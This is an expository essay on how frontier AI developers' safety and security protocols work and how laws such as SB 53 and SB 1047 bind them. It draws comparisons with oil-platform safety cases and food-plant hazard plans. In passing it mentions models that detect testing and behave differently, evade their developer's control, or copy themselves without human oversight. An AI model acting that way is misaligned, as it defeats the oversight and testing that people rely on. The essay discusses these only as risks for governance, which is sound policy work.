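# Safety and Security Protocols with Flexible Policies as a Way for Frontier AI Developers to Comply with the Law

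## What a safety and security protocol is, and where its flexibility lies

A safety and security protocol is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets out how it will find, judge and reduce the risk that its most capable models contribute to a catastrophe. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. New York and Illinois have since approved similar laws, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commit to keeping one. Lawmakers have left much of the substance to the developers, who decide what level of danger calls for action, how to test for it and what to do when a model reaches it.

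A safety and security protocol is a developer's written set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The document has no settled name. "Safety and security protocol" is the term in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. SB 53 uses "frontier AI framework", and the EU code uses "Safety and Security Framework". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists the companies' own titles, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

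### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines the two terms that determine what a protocol covers. The statute, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad range of data, produces general-purpose output and suits many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later rounds, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing power is an imperfect proxy for ability because, as CSIS points out, more efficient methods may give smaller models the abilities of frontier ones. The EU's corresponding threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and its AI Office can also designate models that fall below it.

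SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that the public could already get elsewhere does not count. The definition therefore excludes much of what people complain about in AI, such as biased decisions or small-scale fraud. According to CSIS, European rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm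 to infrastructure or the environment.

### From a named risk to a decision

Protocols differ in detail but follow much the same order. The developer first names the risks it will track. Most name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and a minority add others, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. For each risk, the developer works out how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, then sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards when a model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues describe this pairing of threshold and safeguards as an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, then the developer will strengthen security, restrict access and monitor use.

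Developers then test the model with sets of questions and practical tasks, and they employ red teams, testers who play the part of an attacker. A good test draws out everything the model can do, because a real attacker might give it extra tools or train it further. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' protocols against 65 criteria. They also want a safety margin in the threshold, since dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly. Tests can mislead, because models increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

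If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Stelling and colleagues sort these into containment measures, which protect the model's weights (the numbers in the trained model) from theft; deployment measures, such as filters and usage monitoring, which limit misuse; and assurance processes, which supply evidence that a model capable of causing harm will not do so. The developer checks that the safeguards work, judges the remaining risk, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The developer makes the same decision about internal use (use within the company), because a model can evade oversight before any customer uses it. Afterwards, the developer repeats the tests from time to time and reviews the protocol.

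Suppose that an imaginary developer, Larkfield, worries that its next model could help an untrained person to produce a dangerous pathogen. Under its protocol, a model crosses the threshold if people who use it are twice as likely to write a workable laboratory plan as people who have only the internet. To leave a margin, Larkfield treats a ratio of 1.5 between the two groups' success rates as an alert. It recruits 80 volunteers without laboratory training, gives half of them the model, and has virologists grade everyone's plans for growing a harmless stand-in organism. Ten of the 40 people with only the internet succeed (25%), as do 17 of the 40 with the model (42.5%). The ratio is therefore 1.7, which is above the alert level but below the threshold.

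That result lies above the alert and below the threshold, but it is uncertain. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.9 to about 3.2, so the trial is consistent with both no help at all and a tripling of success. Larkfield cannot show that the model is below the threshold, so it decides to act as though the model had crossed it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several real developers also could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold or set off early warnings, and so applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

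Larkfield installs a filter on biology questions, vets the customers who need the blocked material and tightens security around the model's weights. Its protocol also requires that no more than 10 of 1,000 harmful requests from a red team get a useful answer. In the first round 30 requests get one, and after engineers retrain the filter, 8 do. The chief executive reads the results and approves release through Larkfield's own website, but not publication of the weights, which would let anyone run the model without the filter. A small, vetted team keeps an unfiltered copy for internal use. Larkfield will run the tests again in six months.

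### Four kinds of flexibility

A policy in a protocol is flexible when the developer, rather than the law, chooses its threshold, test, safeguard or wording and may change that choice. Larkfield's careful handling of its biology test depended on such choices at every stage.

If Larkfield had set its threshold at a tripling of success, with an alert at 2, the same ratio of 1.7 would have triggered nothing. It could also have compared its model with a rival's instead of with the internet alone. If 16 of 40 volunteers succeeded with a rival's model that was already on sale, Larkfield's model would appear to add almost nothing (17 successes against 16, a ratio of 1.06), although both models would give far more help than the internet alone. Stelling and colleagues found that several protocols do measure risk relative to competitors, which means that one company's lower standards can pull down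 the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counters that a fixed threshold may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Many real thresholds are not numerical. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check, and they typically relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

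Larkfield also chose its safeguards. If its protocol had allowed 50 harmful requests in 1,000 to get through instead of 10, the first version of the filter would have passed. The company could even have left the filter out and promised to develop suitable protections when needed. Developers often make such promises, according to Stelling and colleagues, and they are more precise about security than about misuse. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve protocols would score 74% for containment and only 40% for deployment measures. One likely reason is that security teams could borrow established cybersecurity standards, while no comparable standards existed for preventing misuse of an AI model.

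A developer also has flexibility in how it interprets its own protocol. Suppose Larkfield's protocol forbids "release" until the filter passes, and the sales department wants to give 200 business customers an early preview. Larkfield itself decides whether a preview is a release, and whether a volunteer who once took a laboratory course counts as untrained, at a moment when it would like to sell the model. Looser language gives a developer even more flexibility. Most of the protocols in the study use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" where they deal with pausing development, and the company's executives usually make the final decision.

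Larkfield may also amend the document. After measuring a ratio of 1.7, it could raise the alert from 1.5 to 2 and continue, as long as it published the change with a justification, which SB 53 requires within 30 days of a material modification. The company might have learned that an alert at 1.5 produces repeated false alarms, or it might only want to release a product. Outsiders need its reasons to tell which, and companies do not always give them. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind replaced some firm commitments with discretionary ones without clear justification, while Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

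Some vagueness is reasonable because methods for measuring catastrophic risk from AI are young, and a rule that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. A protocol can help a company to learn, or it can let outsiders hold the company to account, and Stelling and colleagues judge that current protocols are better suited to learning. The twelve protocols scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%, against criteria that draw on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. A company that adopted every best provision already in use among its peers would reach 54%, so a good part of the vagueness seems to be a choice rather than a necessity. However, the scores measure documents, and a company with a vague protocol may still be careful in practice.

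### Three ways to regulate a hazard

Legislators could take some of these choices away from the developer. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes ways to regulate a hazard by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Officials can prescribe the measures the firm takes (technology-based regulation), prescribe the results it achieves (performance-based regulation), or require it to plan (management-based regulation).

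| Way to regulate | What it would mean for Larkfield | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe measures | Every developer must install a specified biology filter | Firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable |
| Prescribe results | No model may more than double a novice's success in an official test | Officials can measure the result accurately and cheaply |
| Require a plan | Each developer must write its own thresholds, tests and safeguards | Firms differ or change quickly, and results are hard to measure |

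Requiring plans seems to suit frontier AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI models are too varied in their design and uses, and change too fast, for regulators to specify the right measures in advance. Results are also hard to prescribe, because harmful outputs are numerous and difficult to define. Catastrophic risk makes this harder still, because officials cannot wait for a disaster to happen before judging results. They would have to rely on uncertain tests like Larkfield's, where the ratio might be 0.9 or 3.2.

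The leash in the title stands for a required plan. A leash gives a dog room to explore but protects the neighbours only while a person holds the other end, so Coglianese and Crum want continuous human oversight within the firm, possibly with outside audits and access for regulators. They still accept fixed rules where both the danger and the remedy are clear. For example, a law might require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

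Deciding how detailed the required plan should be is harder. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors cannot judge compliance without being arbitrary if the legal criteria are vague, but that firms lose the freedom that made planning attractive when the criteria are very specific.

### Three degrees of legal force

A protocol can also bind the developer that wrote it more or less strictly. If Larkfield had released its model after the first filter test, when 30 harmful requests got through, it would have broken its own limit of 10.

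If the protocol were only a voluntary promise, Larkfield would face criticism and perhaps lose staff or customers, but it would have broken no law about protocols. If the law required Larkfield only to publish its protocol, the public could read the limit of 10, unless Larkfield had redacted it, and anyone who learned the test result could point out the discrepancy, but the release would still be lawful. If the law also required Larkfield to follow what it published, the release would be a violation. SB 53 imposes both duties. California's Attorney General may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer (one whose revenue, with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding year) that fails to comply with its own protocol. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a failure.

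A simple model by Coglianese and Lazer shows when a firm's promise is enough. Let C be the cost of planning and M the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it brings in. Before it plans, the firm can only estimate M, as E(M). Left alone, it will plan if E(M) is greater than C, and it will carry out the plan if M turns out to be positive. If both conditions hold, government doesn't need to compel anything. If neither holds, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case, the firm will neither plan properly nor act on its plan unless it expects a penalty for each failure. Larkfield's filter may well be an example of this last case, since it protects the public but delays a launch and irritates paying customers.

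A firm that must follow its own plan has a reason to keep the plan vague, because it may later violate any precise limit it sets. Coglianese and Lazer expect that, if officials cannot evaluate the planning, firms will write plans that minimise their own costs instead of serving the public. Larkfield could replace its limit of 10 in 1,000 with a promise of "appropriate" filtering, release the first version of the filter and have a fair claim to be in full compliance, which raises the question of what the law adds when the company writes the rule.

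## Earlier laws that required companies to write their own safety plans

Governments required food processors, chemical plants, railways, mines and oil platforms to write their own safety plans before California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union required AI developers to do so. Such laws are a form of management-based regulation. The British rules for oil platforms and the American rules for food plants show how much these laws depend on what the regulator does with a plan once the company has written it.

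### When a required plan can work

The main argument for these laws is that firms know things that officials don't. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm understands the weaknesses of its own staff and equipment, so it can foresee failures that an inspector would miss. Food processing also meets the two conditions that favour requiring a plan, because its firms vary and its results are hard to measure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that even in a business as narrow as fruit juice, no two processors use the same source of ingredients or the same technique, or have identical plants. Perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive.

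In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that understands a hazard but would lose money by fixing it will fix it only if it expects a larger penalty for not doing so. Suppose a plan would cost $500,000 to carry out and the fine for ignoring it is $2 million. If the firm puts the chance of detection at 20%, the expected penalty is $400,000, and ignoring the plan is cheaper. At 30%, the expected penalty is $600,000, so the firm does better to comply. Regulators can therefore get firms to comply by inspecting more often instead of raising the fine.

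A law that makes firms follow their plans, but does not make them plan, can discourage planning. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. The firm will plan as long as planning costs less than $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on, the expected value of planning falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A firm that has already found an expensive problem also has a reason to hide it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to follow plans needs to be accompanied by some duty to plan openly.

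Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Such a requirement can work when the plan saves the firm money, as cutting chemical use often does.

Regulators also need people who can judge a plan. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, advises regulators to choose a type of rule partly based on their capacity to enforce it. The National Academies also observe that governments tend to combine required management systems with narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk.

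### Safety cases in the North Sea

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Until then, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), the government had applied one rigid set of rules to every installation and enforced it by inspection. The report of the public inquiry, known as the Cullen Report, recommended that operators instead identify the hazards on their own platforms and show that they could operate safely.

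The resulting regulations took effect in 1993. They require the operator of each installation to submit a document called a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The operator must show that it has an adequate system for managing health and safety and has reduced, or will reduce, the risks from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. After a transitional period ended on 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

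HSE described the first two years in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Operators submitted all 216 safety cases for existing installations on time. When assessors had a serious concern, they sent the operator an issue note. A Level 1 note meant HSE would not accept the case until the operator resolved the problem, and a Level 2 note meant it might not. By March 1995 assessors had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and operators had resolved 545 of the 588.

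Some of these exchanges led operators to change their installations. One operator replaced six mooring lines, and another agreed to add heat protection along the routes to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig, who had not shown that the risks to the crew were tolerable, withdrew the rig's safety case and stopped marketing it in Britain. Each change cost between about £10,000 and £8 million.

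Most notes had a smaller effect. In a limited sample, about 10% led to tangible safety improvements, 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and the other 45% ended when the operator supplied more information. HSE argues that the indirect effect may be at least as large, because operators who expect close questioning have a reason to find and fix problems before they submit. That is plausible, and some managers agreed, but HSE could not measure the indirect effect.

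HSE also looked at 13 installations, with about 8% of the offshore workforce, whose safety cases contained usable risk figures. The operators' calculations implied four deaths a year before the planned safety work and 1.19 after it, a predicted reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were already rebuilding them, partly for commercial reasons. HSE acknowledged that other regulations and general changes in the industry probably contributed.

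The surveys that HSE commissioned from Aberdeen University support the same conclusion. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten others mainly credited the Cullen Report. The disaster and the inquiry would probably have changed the industry a good deal even without the new law. The researchers estimated that companies had spent about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations by the end of 1995.

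An operator has to update its safety case as the installation changes, but it cannot escape an important commitment just by rewriting it. Under *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (UK Government, 2005), which replaced the original rules, a revision counts as part of the current safety case only if HSE has accepted it or it is of a kind that may take effect without acceptance.

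### Hazard plans in food plants

American meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes. In the 1990s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which regulates meat and poultry, and the FDA, which regulates most other food, began to require plans under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

A company first draws a flow chart of its production process and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It then chooses critical control points, the stages where it can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each one. A plant that makes cooked chicken, for example, might choose the oven as a control point and set a minimum temperature for the centre of the meat. The plan states how staff will check the limit and how often. If a batch misses the limit, staff must find the cause, correct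 it and keep unsafe food off the market. They keep records so that an inspector can compare what they did with the plan.

American companies do not need approval before they use a HACCP plan, although Canada requires it for fish processors. US inspectors may read the plan and the records, take samples and watch the work. The regulator can find a violation if the plan is inadequate or if the company ships contaminated food. The USDA also set its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's powers, partly because they measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

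Early enforcement was weak. Coglianese and Lazer report that the FDA could visit each fish processor only once a year and usually checked a single product line. During about half of the visits, that line was not running, so the inspector could only review paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, more than half of fish processors still had plans that did not meet them.

The USDA had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they were trained for the old method. They could check whether staff followed a plan, but not whether the plan covered the right hazards. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1% of the total, and found significant violations at 44. The hazard analysis was incomplete at 42 of these. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected that reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years.

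Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. The USDA found that *Salmonella* was between about 10% and 60% less common than before HACCP, depending on the type of meat. Illness from the seven bacteria that federal health officials tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These before-and-after comparisons don't include a control group of similar plants without plans, and they can't separate the effect of the plans from that of the USDA's own bacterial limits. Even so, they suggest that a badly enforced planning rule can do some good.

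### Measured effects on pollution

Pollution laws allow better comparisons, because some states required plans and others did not. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied 14 US states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, using data collected over time from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under these laws reduced their total toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their operations to create less pollution in the first place. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash describe an earlier presentation of this research that put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds, relative to comparable plants.

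*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) examined a broader set of state pollution-prevention programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and used differences in when states adopted their programmes to estimate the effect. They found that the programmes reduced an average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%. Many of these programmes offered help rather than requiring plants to plan, so the result supports Bennear's finding only indirectly.

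This evidence is hard to interpret because states chose whether to pass planning laws, and pollution may already have been falling faster in the states that did. Massachusetts reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states without a comparable law also beat the national average. The federal Clean Air Act may also have contributed to the falls, since it covers about half of all reported toxic releases by weight. Bui and Kapon found that the national database often mislabels which chemicals the Act covers, so studies that try to control for the Act may not succeed. Studies can also underestimate a programme's effect, because plants in states without one can learn from others in their industry.

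It is also unclear how far these results apply to disasters. A factory releases chemicals every year and may save money by using less of them, whereas a given firm may never have a catastrophe, whether or not its plan is any good. It is hard to tell, for example, whether required plans reduced chemical accidents. Damage claims in the US chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the federal rule requiring accident-prevention plans dates only from 1992, halfway through the decline.

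### The problem of paper compliance

Critics object that firms will write whatever satisfies the regulator and otherwise carry on as before. Coglianese and Nash report this concern from a conference of researchers and officials, several of whom doubted that planning rules could change managers' attitudes or incentives. One study presented there examined a voluntary federal programme that about 300 metal finishers joined. The firms reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998. Firms could therefore credit the programme with improvements they had already made.

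The incomplete hazard analyses in the food plants are stronger evidence for the objection, because those plants had a legal duty to plan. Some may have lacked expertise, but Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, particularly if the remedy is expensive. Firms are allowed to write their own plans because they have specialist knowledge, but that knowledge also helps them leave things out. An inspector who visits once a year also has to rely on the firm's records for the other days, and one critic of HACCP warned that firms have little reason not to falsify them unless the law protects whistleblowers.

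Defenders of these laws reply that approval, inspection and penalties can limit paper compliance. The British experience partly supports them. HSE's assessors questioned the substance of plans while operators still needed their acceptance, whereas most American meat plants used plans that nobody in government had properly reviewed. However, HSE had 216 safety cases to assess, while the USDA had thousands of plants, and approval is much easier when there are few firms. The regulator must also still check what firms do after approval.

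Coglianese and Nash also describe a clean-up of the Charles River in Boston that provides evidence for penalties. Federal officials set a goal for the whole river and encouraged firms to manage their effects on it. Researchers attributed much of the improvement in water quality to the inspections and enforcement actions that accompanied the goal. Bui and Kapon found that plants changed their releases in response to filing fees and reporting penalties, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that penalties do little when regulators cannot detect violations.

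Private auditors can help a regulator that has too few inspectors. Massachusetts, for example, requires a state-authorised planner to certify each toxic-chemicals plan. But an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator may have to check the auditor as well.

### Features that made plans binding

No single feature was enough in these cases. The plans that constrained companies most did so through some combination of the following:

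- Minimum content: the law lists what every plan must cover, so that an inspector can identify a gap.
- Approval: a regulator with the necessary expertise can reject a weak plan, preferably before the company starts the dangerous activity.
- Inspection: officials can see records and operations, and they visit often enough to compare the two.
- Control over amendments: the company needs permission to make important changes to its plan.
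- Sanctions: the company expects to lose more by breaking the plan than by following it, whether through fines or through losing permission to operate.

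## Voluntary protocols and California's first attempt to require them, 2023 to 2024

AI developers' first protocols had few of the features that made safety plans binding in older industries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs voluntarily between September 2023 and May 2024, and each company decided what to promise and who could waive those promises. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow such protocols and also to meet a standard of care set by law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

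### The first three protocols

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its protocol first. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic credits the idea of a responsible scaling policy to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Anthropic (2023) considered only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion that California later wrote into SB 53. It said such catastrophes could happen if people misused a model, for example to build a biological weapon, or if a model acted and copied itself without human control.

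Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to offer much beyond what a search engine could. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50% on a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could survive and replicate on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

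Anthropic planned to test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is a measure of scale that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The company designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a buffer of about sixfold growth in effective compute before the real danger threshold. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would therefore be tested again after fourfold growth, before it reached that threshold.

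If a test was triggered before the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could resume after writing new tests and updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them. Before an ASL-3 model could be released, world-class experts would also have to spend dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get help from it in causing a catastrophe.

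Anthropic's board of directors had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the board's members. The company also had to publish a change before acting on it. These requirements prevented executives from quietly changing a threshold during a launch, but the company still made the final decision. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and promised to consult governments first.

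OpenAI released its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months later. The company tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. It planned to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. In the weapons category, a model would count as medium if it gave meaningful help to existing experts, high if it let someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known threat, and critical if it let anyone do so. In the persuasion category, a model would count as critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

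OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower. A model with dangerous biological knowledge could therefore still be sold if a filter lowered its rating to medium, and OpenAI suggested that selling only to trusted parties might lower it enough. A model that rated high without safeguards also required tighter security against theft. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and the document's sample scorecard has the placeholders "X%" and "Y%" instead of test results.

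OpenAI's preparedness team was to run the tests and report every month to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appointed. The group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also act without the group. Changes to the framework followed the same process, so unless the board objected, an executive who wanted to launch a product could change the rule that blocked it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, judged that the framework exceeded expectations but was very vague in places and relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit. A later version of the *Preparedness Framework* tracks three risk categories instead of four.

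Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework defined seven "critical capability levels" across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach one level if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and another if it could fully automate cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

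Google DeepMind promised less than the other two companies about what it would do when a model triggered an early warning. It would draw up a response plan and, if safeguards were not ready, put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. It described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models, but postponed deciding which level each dangerous ability required. It did not expect the framework to be in operation until early 2025, and it did not name anyone who would make decisions or approve changes. One critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

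None of the three companies put a number on its main biological threshold. Anthropic wrote of "substantially" increased risk, OpenAI of "meaningfully improved" assistance and Google DeepMind of "significantly enabling" a non-expert. Under any of these wordings, Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model raised novices' success from 25% to 42.5%, could have argued either that its model crossed the threshold or that it didn't. The companies gave a few numbers elsewhere as examples, such as a model that more than doubled a skilled operator's speed, in OpenAI's medium rating for cyberattacks, and a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, in one of Google DeepMind's research levels. Anthropic also closed one loophole by excluding other companies' models from its baseline.

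### The promises made at Seoul

Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, as well as the three that already had protocols. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

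Each company also agreed that its framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, which the three existing protocols did not make possible for biology.

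*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published in September 2024, counted only four companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer called Magic. The total later rose to twelve, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and helped to popularise these frameworks. By then four more companies had joined the original sixteen, so twelve of twenty had a framework, including ten of the original sixteen.

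IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing, nor had two of the later signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax. They included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. The count was still twelve in December 2025, when METR updated its comparison of the policies.

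Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise either. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen had not fully met their commitments. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among them, although Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft. OpenAI (2025) gave its own account of how it had met its voluntary commitments, describing its safety teams and advisory group. Signatories could assess their own compliance in this way because the governments had not appointed anyone else to do it.

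Nobody could enforce the commitments, which were voluntary and included no penalty and no procedure for deciding whether a company had broken them. Each company set its own thresholds, could change its approach if it publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details. Governments could do little about a company that fell short, as they had already found with an earlier promise. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that three of the four had not done so by late April. The magazine asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

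The Seoul commitments probably still did some good, since the number of published frameworks tripled. But companies could also see legislation coming, and it is hard to know how many would have published a framework without that prospect.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called it a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made. The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

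The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a safety and security protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols" that a developer uses to manage the risks of its models throughout their life. The protocols also had to make compliance with them a condition of training, operating or possessing a model. The wording may have come from Anthropic, which had announced its policy in 2023 as "a series of technical and organizational protocols".

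The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing power would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. If the price of computing fell by half, a developer could have used twice as much before reaching $100 million. SB 53 later replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

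These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes committed by a largely unsupervised model. Other comparably grave harms counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

Before it began to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut the model down completely, protect it against theft and misuse, and put a written protocol into effect. The protocol had to include the following:

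- protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's legal duty to take reasonable care
- requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed them
- tests of whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- an account of how the tests dealt with later changes, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards
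- the conditions that would lead to a full shutdown
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

The requirement for objective detail was meant to prevent vague promises. Larkfield would probably have violated the law as soon as it published a protocol that promised only "appropriate" filtering.

The developer had to carry out the protocol as written, make senior staff responsible for compliance and review the document every year. It had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and information that might endanger the public. California's Attorney General could demand the full version. However, no official had to approve a protocol before training began, whereas the British regulator had to approve safety cases for oil platforms. The developer could also amend its protocol without permission if it published any material change within 30 days.

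The bill relied mainly on private auditors rather than a state inspector. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, under rules set by the state, and give the auditor unredacted documents. The auditor would have reported any violations and assessed the developer's internal controls, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, which is also a weakness of private auditing in other industries, although an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could have been fined.

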